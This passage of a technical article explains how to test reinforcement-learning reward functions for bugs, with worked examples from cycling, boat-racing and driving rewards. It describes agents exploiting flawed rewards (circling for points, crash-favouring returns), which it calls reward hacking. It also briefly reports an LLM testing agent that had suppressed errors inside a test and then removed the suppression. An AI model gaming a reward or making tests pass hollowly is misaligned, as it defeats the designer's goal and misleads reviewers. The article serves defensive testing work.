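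The library also tests learning algorithms. Each is built around a formula that updates a table of estimated returns, and an error in that formula, like one in a reward function, produces a wrong number instead of a crash. Varshosaz and colleagues therefore wrote a small language for describing these formulas and a deliberately simple interpreter that computes the update from the description. A differential test runs the interpreter and the ordinary implementation on the same inputs and checks statistically that their average results agree.

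### What the tests killed

The researchers tested eight problems, most of them textbook exercises such as Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car builds up momentum to climb a hill. The largest, Pumping, has 92,160 observable states and came from a project with a public utility that operates pumping stations for drinking water. The researchers generated the mutants with Stryker4s, the Scala version of a widely available mutation tool, and ran the experiment ten times for each problem. When the score varied between runs, they reported the lowest.

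| Problem | Tests | Mutants killed | Mutants survived | Score | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping | 31 | 43 | 16 | 73% | 1,787 |
| Mountain Car | 20 | 24 | 7 | 77% | 34 |
| Braking Car | 17 | 25 | 0 | 100% | 43 |
| Windy Grid | 17 | 7 | 0 | 100% | 31 |
| Cliff Walking | 13 | 31 | 1 | 97% | 5 |
| Simple Maze | 15 | 26 | 2 | 93% | 8 |
| Golf | 12 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 7 |
| K-arm Bandit | 5 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 7 |

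The paper's abstract summarizes this as 90% of mutants killed for 75% of the subjects, meaning six of the eight problems scored 90% or more. Three of those six had ten or fewer valid mutants, including the bandit, which had two. Adding up the columns gives 167 kills out of 194, or 86%. Pumping, the only problem from industry, and Mountain Car account for 23 of the 27 survivors.

Varshosaz and colleagues give two reasons why some mutants survived. Many differed from the original only at extreme values that the generators didn't produce, much like mutant B. Others, for example in Pumping, changed a condition that selects among overlapping ranges. Where the ranges overlap, both the original and the mutant can give acceptable results, so the researchers considered it infeasible to tell them apart with a test.

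They then reran the experiment with only the generic tests, which a programmer gets without writing anything new. These tests killed more than 48% of the mutants in every problem except Pumping, a good result for no extra work. But most of the kills came from checks on how the code rounds states and recognizes the end of an episode. They show little about rewards, which the generic tests barely examine.

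The researchers report no separate count for mutants in reward code, and Stryker4s could produce only some of the relevant kinds. It changes conditions, comparisons, logical operators, Boolean values, method calls and text. It could replace the crash check in the car's reward, and since no Braking Car mutant survived, the suite must have caught any such change. But Stryker4s doesn't alter arithmetic in Scala, so it couldn't have produced mutant C or flipped the sign of the braking penalty. The researchers wrote a script to swap arithmetic operators in the learning algorithms. The tests killed six of the 11 resulting mutants, and the compiler rejected the other five. They didn't run this script on the reward functions, where arithmetic is most of the code.

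Random tests also complicate the scoring because some of the library's checks, such as whether the agent explores as often as it should, are statistical and occasionally fail on correct code. A looser threshold reduces these false alarms but lets more mutants through. Varshosaz and colleagues set their thresholds by trial and error and write that the field needs more systematic methods.

### The faults that developers report

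A high mutation score matters only if the planted bugs resemble real ones. Among the simulator bugs, the one that gave a fallen robot the healthy bonus resembles a planted bug, because it amounts to a missing condition. The bug that moved a maze's goal too early is a different kind, since no change to a single token would produce it.

Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, looked for real faults more systematically. They examined 2,787 items from GitHub and from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and arrived at 48 types of fault in reinforcement learning projects. Eight of them concern the reward. Their descriptions also indicate which of these a property could catch:

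| Fault | Could a property catch it? |
|---|---|
| Badly chosen terms or weights | No, because the right weights depend on what the designer wants |
| Reward too rare to learn from | A test can measure how rare it is, but not how rare is too rare |
| No reward defined for some behaviour | Yes if the code crashes, but a silent zero is harder to spot |
| Shaping potential not zero at the end of an episode | Yes |
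| Missing scaling | Only if the designer has specified a range |
| Unnecessary scaling | Only if the designer has specified a range |
| Reward wrapper applied after the observations are normalized | Yes, because turning normalization off should leave the reward unchanged |
| Badly chosen discount factor | No, because it isn't part of the reward code |

The potential in the fourth row is a score for each state, like LunarLander's `shaping`. To guide the agent, the designer adds the change in this score at each step to the reward. If the score isn't zero when the episode ends, the agent keeps an amount of reward that depends on where it finished. A one-line property can check that the score is zero in every final state. Most of the other faults are questions of design, like the size of Humanoid's healthy bonus.

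The catalogue probably understates simple coding mistakes. Thomas and colleagues built on an earlier list of faults and dropped some categories partly because they were generic coding errors. They also kept only Stack Exchange questions that had an accepted answer and included code, and programmers don't ask about mistakes they never notice, such as a flipped sign. In the experience of Varshosaz and colleagues, by contrast, simple properties quickly expose most of the main bugs, because programmers write a new problem definition for each task, while many people have already run the standard algorithms. Their evidence is their own work and conversations with other developers, so how common each kind of reward bug is remains unclear.

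Thomas and colleagues also turned their catalogue into a mutation tool, but this tool alters how an agent trains and counts the alteration as detected when the resulting agents fail significantly more often than agents trained normally. They trained ten agents for each version to allow for random variation. Of the three reward-related changes they proposed, they implemented only the change to the discount factor, because making a reward sparser or rescaling it would require custom code for each environment.

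The discount results show that training is an unreliable way to detect bugs. In LunarLander, every altered discount factor tested made the agents measurably worse. In CartPole with PPO, a popular training algorithm, only one in five did. A mistake can therefore have no visible effect on the agent's performance, which is a good reason to test the reward code directly.

### What it costs to write properties

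The generators for all the problems in Varshosaz and colleagues' study total 68 lines, and for every problem except Pumping, running the tests on all the mutants took less than a minute on a laptop. The library, *Symsim*, has no release yet and uses a lot of memory, according to its project page. Most reward functions are in Python, so a team would probably rewrite the properties in Hypothesis.

Deciding what should be true is the harder part. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, cite this as the reason that property-based testing is less popular than ordinary unit testing, and they tried giving the job to a language model. Their agent is a set of written instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It reads Python code and its documentation, proposes properties, writes them as Hypothesis tests, and runs them. When a test fails, it checks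 whether the test or the code is at fault. It also checks whether passing tests are meaningful. In one run, the agent identified that it had wrapped a whole test in code that suppressed errors. It removed this code, and the test then found a bug.

The researchers, three of whom list Anthropic as an affiliation, ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports at a cost of $5,474, or $5.56 each. They discarded the lowest-scoring fifth, drew 50 reports at random from the rest, and judged 56% of these valid and 32% both valid and worth reporting to the package's maintainers. With only 50 reports, the true share of valid ones could plausibly be between 42% and 70%. The two reviewers also disagreed often before they discussed their verdicts. The model then ranked all the reports, and the researchers judged 18 of the 21 with the top score valid.

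Maaz and colleagues calculate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug, assuming that the discarded fifth contained valid bugs at the same rate. If it contained none, the cost would be about $12.40. Human time costs more. In a later phase, which they describe in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, three paid experts spent an average of an hour per bug reviewing the most serious reports.

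One of the confirmed bugs closely resembles a reward bug. A function in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values, but rounding errors sometimes made it return a negative number. A bounds check like the one for the room exposed the error, and the maintainers accepted a fix.

The failures are equally relevant to reward functions. The agent reported that a date library's `easter` function sometimes returned a date that wasn't a Sunday, but the maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function supports different calendar systems. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is correct.

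The agent is instructed to test only properties that are stated in the code's documentation or comments, or implied by how other code uses it. Hopper's documentation said that only a healthy robot gets the healthy bonus, so an agent that read it would have had enough information to write the failing test. The reward function for the robot in the room has no documentation. The variable name `progress` suggests that moving away shouldn't be rewarded, which might be enough to find the absolute-value bug, but nothing in the code indicates whether effort should lower or raise the reward, so for mutant C the agent would have to guess or ask. Hypothesis now offers the agent as a command for Claude Code, so a designer can get a first list of properties with little work. She still has to read the list and remove any that don't match what she wants.

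## Rewards that pay for going in circles

The weakness in the braking car's reward appears only in the total penalty for a whole stop. An older and better-known failure of this kind is a reward function for riding a bicycle that looked reasonable at every step but rewarded the rider for making no progress.

The bicycle was a computer simulation at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), an article in the Danish magazine *Kvant*, described the first stage. The agent knew how far the bicycle leaned, how quickly the lean was changing, and the position and movement of the handlebars. At each time step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. The only feedback was a punishment for falling over, after which the bicycle started again from the same spot. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides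 was 7 metres. On average the agent fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds, at which point training stopped.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, then wanted the agent to ride to a goal as well. An agent that can barely balance seldom reaches a distant goal by chance, so a reward for arriving gives it almost nothing to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe how experts usually replace a reward that matches the task exactly, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with one that gives reward more often, found by trial and error. Adding rewards to guide the agent is called shaping, a term from behavioural psychology.

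Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that went towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half. Circling is also physically stable on a bicycle, which made it easy to learn.

### What a loop should pay

A loop is a trajectory that ends in the state where it began. A robot that is back where it started has made no progress, whatever route it took, so a reward for progress should add up to zero around every loop:

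```
r(s0, s1) + r(s1, s2) + … + r(s(T−1), s0) = 0
```

This property covers a fault that single-step checks can excuse. Suppose the designer of the room robot decides that it shouldn't lose reward for moving away, and writes

```
progress = max(0, dist(p, g) − dist(q, g))
```

The strict progress check from the room example would fail, because two steps that lead away by different amounts now earn the same reward. But she chose that behaviour, so she would probably change "more than" to "at least as much as", and the check would pass.

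Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are safe. The designer picks a potential Φ, such as LunarLander's shaping score, and adds to the task's own reward

```
F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
```

for every step from s to s'. Adding F never changes which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. They traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that don't have this form.

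The proof that loops are harmless takes a few lines. With discounting, the total over T steps is

```
  γΦ(s1)    − Φ(s0)
+ γ²Φ(s2)   − γΦ(s1)
+ γ³Φ(s3)   − γ²Φ(s2)
+ …
+ γ^T Φ(sT) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s(T−1))

= γ^T Φ(sT) − Φ(s0)
```

Everything in the middle cancels. Around a loop, the first and last states are the same state s, which leaves

```
(γ^T − 1) Φ(s)
```

This is zero when γ = 1. For any smaller γ, it is zero only for loops that start where Φ is zero. A test that adds up discounted rewards must compare the total with this value, because a test that always expects zero will fail on correct code.

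### One lap of the bicycle

In this example, the goal is at (0, 0) and the bicycle rides in a circle of radius 30 metres around (100, 0). It starts at the point farthest from the goal, 130 metres away. In the table, each quarter of the lap is one step, and the simplified rewards give one point for each metre the bicycle gets closer to the goal. The last column uses Φ = −distance and γ = 0.99.

| Quarter | Distance to goal | Approach only | Signed distance | Potential-based |
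|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 → 104.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 26.6 |
| 2 | 104.4 → 70 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 35.1 |
| 3 | 70 → 104.4 | 0 | −34.4 | −33.4 |
| 4 | 104.4 → 130 | 0 | −25.6 | −24.3 |
| Lap | | 60 | 0 | 5.1 (discounted) |

The approach-only reward gives 60 points for this lap, but the property requires 0, so the test fails. It would fail on practically any other lap too, since a loop gets no reward only if no step brings the agent closer to the goal. Three laps total 180 points, more than the 130 for riding straight to the goal.

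The 5.1 in the last column is the value the formula gives, (0.99⁴ − 1) × (−130), not a smaller version of the same fault. A bicycle that could stand still at the starting point for four steps would earn the same 5.1. If Φ is zero when the episode ends, shaping adds a discounted total of 130 to every ride that reaches the goal, whatever its route, and the total for a bicycle that circles forever approaches 130 too. Shaping therefore favours none of these rides, and the task's own reward for arriving determines which is best. This result depends on Φ being zero at the end of an episode, which is why the catalogue of real faults in the last section included a potential that isn't.

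Whether an agent exploits the approach-only reward depends on the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.99 per metre ridden, the straight ride is worth about 73 and endless circling about 43. If γ is 0.999, the straight ride is worth about 122 and circling about 330. At either value, the rider can do better by riding almost to the goal and circling next to it, unless arriving earns a large reward. An agent trained with the lower value might ride to the goal, and its designer might conclude that the reward was fine, but the reward fails the loop test at both values.

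Many real rewards leave out γ. The room's progress term and LunarLander's shaping are both plain differences, even though training usually discounts. Their rewards sum to zero around a loop without discounting, but with γ = 0.99 the signed-distance lap totals about +1.1 starting from the far side and about −1.3 starting from the near side. Ng and colleagues' guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover these rewards. The effect is small compared with 60 points per lap, and it nudges the agent towards being near the goal, which is usually harmless. The sensible test for these rewards is to sum them around a loop without discounting and check that the total is zero.

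### How to generate loops

The easiest method is to take a random path and walk it backwards. Here it is for the room, using the same `point` and `step` generators as before and a function `progress` that returns the progress term alone:

```
@given(g=point, start=point, steps=st.lists(step, min_size=1, max_size=20))
def test_loops_pay_nothing(g, start, steps):
    path = [start]
    for s in steps:
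        q = add(path[-1], s)
        if in_room(q):
            path.append(q)
    loop = path + path[-2::-1]
    total = sum(progress(p, q, g) for p, q in zip(loop, loop[1:]))
    assert abs(total) < 1e-9
```

With the approach-only term, this test fails on every draw in which the robot moves. Shrinking reduces the failure to a robot that starts on the goal at (0, 0), steps up to (0, 1), and steps back, earning 1 point. With the absolute-value bug, the test would fail the same way, but the robot would earn 2 points.

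A real bicycle can't ride backwards, but that doesn't matter if the test calls the reward function directly with pairs of positions. Everything the potential depends on has to return to its starting value. For the room, that is only the position, but a lander's speed and tilt would have to return as well.

Tests that reverse a path miss one kind of fault. For example, a robot might have to fetch something from the far side of a corridor that runs around a courtyard. Its designer gives it one point for each degree it moves clockwise around the courtyard's centre and takes one away for each degree it moves back. If the robot walks 90 degrees and returns, the total is zero, so the test passes. But the robot can also keep going clockwise and earn 360 points per circuit without ever fetching anything.

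To catch this, the tester can treat positions as points in a graph, connect those that are one step apart, and run a random walk until it revisits a point. The part of the walk between the two visits is a loop. Most loops would be a single step out and back, so the tester should prevent the walk from immediately reversing. In a corridor one metre wide, that rule forces the walk all the way around the courtyard. In a wider corridor, many loops will be small squares that don't go around anything, so the test could still miss the problem.

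On a small graph, the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which programmers normally use to find shortest paths, can check every loop at once. It starts by giving every point a score of 0. For each possible step from p to q, it adds the step's reward to p's score, and the sum replaces q's score if it is higher. The algorithm then goes through all the steps again, in repeated rounds. The room has 121 grid points, so a path that never visits a point twice has at most 120 steps. If any score still rises in the 121st round, some loop must have a positive total reward, and tracing back the steps that raised the scores reveals which one. Counting standing still, the room has 561 possible steps, so a search takes at most about 68,000 comparisons for each position of the goal.

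If the scores stop rising, no loop on that grid gives a positive total reward. This is a stronger result than a hundred passing examples, although it doesn't cover positions between the grid points. The check also misses other mistakes. A reward that is always zero passes. A reward with a flipped sign, which rewards the robot for moving away from the goal, also passes because it is still a difference of potentials. The progress check from the room example catches both.

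### The boat in the lagoon

The most famous circling agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people would understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing and included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games.

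The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) uses the same example to illustrate shaping and describes the targets as an extra reward that changed the best policy. In OpenAI's account, the reward was the game's own score. If the targets were added to a reward for finishing, a tester could remove them or convert them to potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues showed preserves the best policy under the original reward. If the score is the whole reward, there is no original reward to preserve. The game counted the score correctly, and the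 mistake was to choose it as a stand-in for winning the race.

A random loop generator would probably have missed this loop. The boat has to be in the lagoon, its circle has to pass through all three targets, and each lap has to take about as long as the targets need to reappear. Reversing a path doesn't help either, because the score comes from a running game and can't be calculated for an arbitrary pair of positions. An exact search would need a model of the lagoon that records the boat's position, its heading and the time until each target reappears. With 400 positions, 8 headings and 10 possible waiting times for each target, the lagoon alone would have 3.2 million states.

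A tester who knew that the targets reappear could write a simpler test, which hits one target, waits, hits it again, and checks whether the second hit scores. It does, and the test doesn't need to reproduce the circle or its timing. But this result wouldn't be enough to show that the reward is flawed, because the game's designers made the targets reappear on purpose. The tester would still have to check whether a boat can score more by staying in one place than by completing a race. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's behaviour might have prevented the circling. This seems right, since anyone who watched a minute of video would have noticed it.

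When a reward depends on events or dangerous moments that the designer can't easily turn into a potential, she can limit how often the agent receives it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated pedestrian to find situations in which a mobile factory robot would hit it. A collision earned between 100 and 200 points. To guide the search, the pedestrian also earned a small score for being near the moving robot, which rose as it got closer. In one version of the reward, it received this score at every time step. At half a metre the score is about 0.61, so 165 such steps would be worth as much as the mildest collision, before discounting. In the other version, it received only the highest of these scores, at the end of the episode.

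Huck and colleagues found that exploits, which they call reward hacking, could severely hamper the search, and that a suitable reward could reduce or prevent them. The version that paid only for the highest score found more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 test set-ups, against 19 for the version that paid at every step. It also satisfies a metamorphic relation that a tester can check without any potential:

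```
return(path with one loop repeated) ≤ return(path)
```

The boat's reward function would fail this test as soon as the tester repeated a lap of the lagoon, but she would have to know about the lagoon first.

### When the task is to go round

Some robots are supposed to go in circles. A guard robot that patrols a warehouse should earn reward for each round, so a test that requires zero reward for a loop would raise a false alarm. A better property for the guard is that a round of all the checkpoints earns more than an equally long walk around just one. A delivery robot that returns to the depot after dropping off a parcel has not completed a loop, because the parcel has moved. A test that compares only the robot's position will report a failure on correct code. Ant's healthy bonus would also fail the zero-reward test, so the test should cover only the progress term.

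Lap racing needs a more careful version of the property. On a 1,000-metre circuit that pays one point per metre, a full lap forwards should pay 1,000, a full lap backwards −1,000, and any loop that doesn't go all the way round should pay nothing. This catches a mistake that is easy to make at the finish line, where the car's position along the track jumps from 999 back to 0. A Python programmer might deal with the jump like this:

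```
progress = (new − old) % 1000
```

Crossing the line now correctly earns 1 point. But in Python the remainder of −1 divided by 1,000 is 999, so a car that reverses by a metre anywhere on the track earns 999 points. Driving a metre forwards and a metre back therefore earns as much as a full lap, and the reversed-path test fails on the first loop in which the car moves.

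## Driving rewards that rank a crash above a safe trip

Most trajectories have no known correct total reward, but people can often say which of two should earn more. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used such comparisons to check reward functions for self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers that trained driving agents with reinforcement learning and studied ten in detail, mostly by corresponding with their authors. They had to ask because only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

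They propose eight checks. Some need only the reward code, while others need a trained agent or the history of the design.

| Check | What it looks for | Possible before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of an outcome | Yes, by reading the code |
| Preference order | A worse trajectory that earns more than a better one | Yes, as an automatic test |
| Indifference point | Too much tolerance for crashes | Yes, as an automatic test, once somebody sets an acceptable crash rate |
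| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No, it starts from what trained agents do |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward | Yes, by reading the code |
| Redundant attributes | Outcomes that the reward counts twice | Yes, by reading the code |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until an agent learned well | No, it concerns the design history |
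| Incomplete description | Missing details such as the discount factor | Yes, by reading the documentation |

The first check alone flagged 13 of the 19 papers. For example, one reward function penalized every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A program can run only the second and third checks.

### Arrive, stay parked, crash

Knox and colleagues compare three trajectories: the car arrives safely, stays parked, or drives well until halfway and then crashes. They presume that any stakeholder would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain collision, so the returns should decrease in that order.

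Isele and colleagues published a reward in 2018 for crossing an intersection. It is −0.01 for each time step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and that a parked car waits out the time limit of 20 seconds, or 100 steps:

```
arrive     20 × (−0.01) + 1     =    0.8
parked    100 × (−0.01)         =   −1
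crash      10 × (−0.01) − 10    =  −10.1
```

The order is right. The reward that came with CARLA, an open driving simulator, is a different matter:

```
reward = metres of progress + 0.05·(gain in speed, km/h) − 0.00002·(collision damage)
         − 2·(overlap with the sidewalk) − 2·(overlap with the other lane)
```

On a one-kilometre route, a car that arrives at 60 km/h earns 1,003 points, a car that crashes halfway earns 501, and a parked car earns 0. Knox and colleagues assume that damage ranges from 0 to 1, so wrecking the car loses 0.00002 points, which 0.02 millimetres of progress offsets. The penalty for swerving out of the lane before the crash is 100,000 times as large.

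They could estimate returns for nine of the ten papers, since collisions seem to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. These are six of the nine:

| Task | Arrives | Stays parked | Crashes halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 |
| Driving through a crowd | −31 | −120 | −2,342 |
| Urban driving, CARLA's own reward | 1,003 | 0 | 501 |
| Roundabout | 1,225 | −50 | 601.5 |
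| Urban driving at a target speed | 1,200 | 25 | 599 |
| Urban driving with a motion planner | 550 | −3,711 | 175 |

Only the first two rows have the right order. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked, although all nine gave the highest return to arriving. Most of the seven reward speed or distance at every step, and the reward accumulated over half a trip far exceeds the penalty for the crash that ends it.

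These returns are estimates, because Knox and colleagues had to assume a route length and a speed for most of the papers. They expect that other reasonable assumptions would leave the order unchanged, which is plausible given the wide gaps. For the crash in the crowd, they mistakenly print −515.71, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The −2,342 in the table includes it and fits the rest of their calculation.

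### How many good trips make up for a crash

Passing the ordering test doesn't make a reward function safe, because a policy rarely offers a choice between certain arrival and certain collision. It arrives on most trips and crashes on some. The indifference point is the success rate p at which such a policy earns the same on average as a parked car:

```
G(parked) = p·G(arrive) + (1 − p)·G(crash)
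```

where G is the return. For the intersection,

```
p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835
```

A safe crossing earns 1.8 more than staying parked and a crash earns 9.1 less, so about five safe crossings make up for one crash. Adding the half crossing that ended in the crash gives 5.56 crossings of about 20 metres each, or 0.11 kilometres per collision. Any policy that crashes less often than that earns more than one that refuses to drive. The reward for driving through a crowd has a stricter threshold of 1.02 kilometres per collision. Under the seven rewards that failed the ordering test, a car that crashes on every trip earns more than a parked one.

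Knox and colleagues compare these distances with police-reported collisions in the United States. As a lenient standard, they estimate the crash rate of a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. All nine reward functions would favour driving over parking at that crash rate. The strictest, the one for crowds, would still favour driving at 2,000 times that rate, which implies that the drunk teenager drives about 2,000 kilometres per collision.

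The comparison is rough because police reports miss minor bumps, one of the nine tasks is a racing game, and intersections are more dangerous per kilometre than open road. But these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

Raising the intersection reward to the drunk teenager's standard would take a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. Designers avoid a penalty that large because an agent crashes constantly early in training, and it would learn to stay parked and never gain the experience it needs to drive. All eight papers that describe their design process report adjusting the reward by trial and error until an agent learned to drive acceptably, which tends to produce a mild crash penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it during training. Either way, the final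 reward function would express the designer's actual tolerance for crashes.

### Adding a crash to any drive

A test with three hand-picked examples is small, but a metamorphic relation extends it to any number of trajectories. Each new test cuts off a collision-free drive at a random step, adds a crash there, and requires the return to fall.

This relation alone would miss most of the failures above. Cutting CARLA's successful drive in half and adding a crash correctly lowers its return from 1,003 to 501. In all nine reward functions, crashing halfway gives a lower return than arriving. The test also has to compare the crash with staying parked. The code below checks both relations for the roundabout reward that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka published in 2019. At speeds up to 5 metres per second, that reward is the car's speed minus 0.1 at every 0.1-second step, and a collision subtracts 10. The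 code omits the terms for steering and leaving the lane.

```
stretch = st.tuples(st.integers(0, 5), st.integers(1, 250))   # speed, number of steps
drives  = st.lists(stretch, min_size=1, max_size=2).map(
              lambda parts: [v for v, n in parts for _ in range(n)])

def total(speeds, crash):
    return sum(v - 0.1 for v in speeds) - (10 if crash else 0)

@given(drive=drives, data=st.data())
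def test_crash_lowers_return(drive, data):
    k = data.draw(st.integers(1, len(drive)))
    crashed = total(drive[:k], crash=True)
    assert crashed < total(drive, crash=False)        # A: the same drive without a crash
    assert crashed < total([0] * 500, crash=False)    # B: parked for the whole 50 seconds
```

Relation B fails on almost every draw. In the smallest failing case, a car that crashes on its first step earns −10.1, while a car that stays parked until the time limit earns −50.

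Relation A fails on a few draws in every hundred because a stationary car loses 0.1 points per step until the episode ends, and a crash ends the episode. After just over a hundred steps, or ten seconds, a stationary car has lost more points than it would have by crashing at the start. A permanently stuck car therefore gets a higher total reward by driving into something. The generator builds each drive from one or two stretches of constant speed, because drawing a new speed at every step would almost never produce a ten-second halt.

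The intersection reward passed the ordering test, but it can produce the same reversal in longer episodes. The penalty for waiting is 0.01 per step, so it takes about 1,000 steps, or 200 seconds, to equal the crash penalty. The episodes in the paper last 20 or 60 seconds, which is too short for the reversal to occur. Raising the time limit to five minutes would allow it without any change to the reward function.

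Discounting can reverse the order as well. Suppose a car earns 1 point per step, loses 100 for a crash, and crashes on step 70:

```
undiscounted      70 − 100        =  −30
with γ = 0.99     50.5 − 50.0     =   +0.5
```

A parked car earns 0. The crash scores less than that without discounting but slightly more with it, because the rewards for driving arrive early and keep most of their value, while the penalty arrives late and loses half. Stronger discounting shrinks the penalty further. One of the urban driving papers used γ = 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second, which reduces a 100-point penalty five seconds ahead to about half a point.

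Knox and colleagues calculate returns without discounting because they treat the discount factor as an aid to training rather than part of the goal. A tester should run the relations both with and without discounting, because the undiscounted version checks what the designer asked for and the discounted version checks what the training algorithm will maximize.

A tester who uses recorded drives doesn't need to invent speeds. Inserting a crash at fifty points in each of a thousand collision-free recordings gives 50,000 pairs of safe and crashed drives. The recordings should be free of collisions because replacing a bad crash with a milder one ought to raise the return. In the crowd-driving reward, the penalty for a collision at speed v is 1,000·(v² + 0.5), which is 1,500 at 1 metre per second and 100,500 at 10 metres per second. Like any test that calls the reward code directly, this one wouldn't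 detect a simulator that fails to report collisions.

### Filtering reward code from language models

Ordering tests are most useful when there are many reward functions to check. Eureka, which uses a language model to write reward code for robots, generates 16 candidates in each of five rounds and trains agents on them to find the best. The more recent *MLREF* (2026) still calls for 81 training runs of 3,000 epochs for each task before the final run.

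*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CARD, a system that tests revised reward code before training on it. CARD trains an agent on the language model's first reward function and records 100 trajectories, including both successes and failures at the task. When the model revises the code, CARD uses the new version to recompute the returns of these trajectories. It trains on the new version only if at least about 80% of the successes rank above the failures. Otherwise, it sends the model the share of successes that ranked correctly and details of two trajectories.

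A training run on these robot-arm tasks took between half an hour and four hours on one graphics card, whereas scoring a hundred recorded trajectories should take seconds. CARD matched or outperformed expert-written rewards on 10 of 12 tasks. In an experiment on three tasks, leaving out the feedback from the ordering test lowered performance significantly. Sun and colleagues don't report how many training runs the test avoided. CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task compared with Eureka's 663,000, mostly because it queried the model 3 times instead of 96.

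CARD compares average reward per step instead of total return. Sun and colleagues chose this because success often ends an episode early, so a failed attempt can collect more reward just by lasting longer. But the agent maximizes the total, so averaging can hide the fault that the test should find. Suppose a robot finishes its task in 100 steps at 0.6 points per step, while another hovers next to the goal for all 500 steps at 0.5. The robot that finishes has the higher average, but the one that hovers has the higher total (250 against 60, or about 50 against 38 with γ = 0.99), so an agent would learn to hover. A filter should compare both the average and the total.

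Filtering out reward functions before training saves more time when training is slow. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write ten reward functions per round for a car-racing game and trained agents on only five. A full training run takes about ten days on one graphics card and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. They used shortened runs of about two days, so skipping five candidates saved around ten days of graphics-card time per round.

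That saving is worthwhile only if the filter keeps the better candidates, and Ma and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't help much. The racing task has no simple test of success, so a second model watched pairs of drives and picked the better one. The filter then scored each new reward function by how many of these choices the function reproduced. Ma and colleagues found afterwards that the filter needed about 100 comparisons before its scores predicted which agents would do better, but each experiment collected 10 per round for at most four rounds. In the first round there were no comparisons, so writing five candidates would have done as well as writing ten.

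*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) uses a different method to screen candidate rewards before training. It repeatedly samples reward terms from the language model and treats wide variation between the samples as a sign of uncertainty. This avoids collecting trajectories, but it would miss an error that appears in every sample.

### Rankings beyond dispute are few

Ordering tests, like the five checks on the room, can't determine the weights, because the pairs everyone agrees on are too far apart. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives an example in which arriving earns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. The order is right, yet a policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9·10 − 0.1·50 = 4 and beats staying parked. Changing −50 to −5 million would leave the order of the three trajectories the same. An ordering test can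 therefore catch a penalty that is missing, has the wrong sign or is absurdly small, as in seven of the nine driving papers, but it can't determine how large the penalty should be.

The indifference point turns a weight into a crash rate, which people can judge. Somebody still has to choose the acceptable rate and make similar decisions about travel time, comfort and fuel. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation already does this for deaths when it weighs cost against safety, and in 2020 it valued preventing one at $11.6 million.

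Another way to find the weights is to ask people to rank more pairs, including close ones. Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a reward function reproduces such rankings. Without ties, it is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total. If 12 of 15 pairs are in the right order, the coefficient is 0.6.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether seeing this score helps designers. They asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a LunarLander reward to match an expert's preferences. Everyone saw the returns for 15 pairs of landings, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. Both averages are very uncertain because there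 were so few participants. The people who saw the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

Rankings can also come from demonstrations. *PROF* (2025) scores reward code by how often an expert's trajectory earns more than one from a mixed collection or a noisy copy of itself. This produces many pairs with little effort, but most are easy to rank because a noisy copy of a good trajectory is usually worse.

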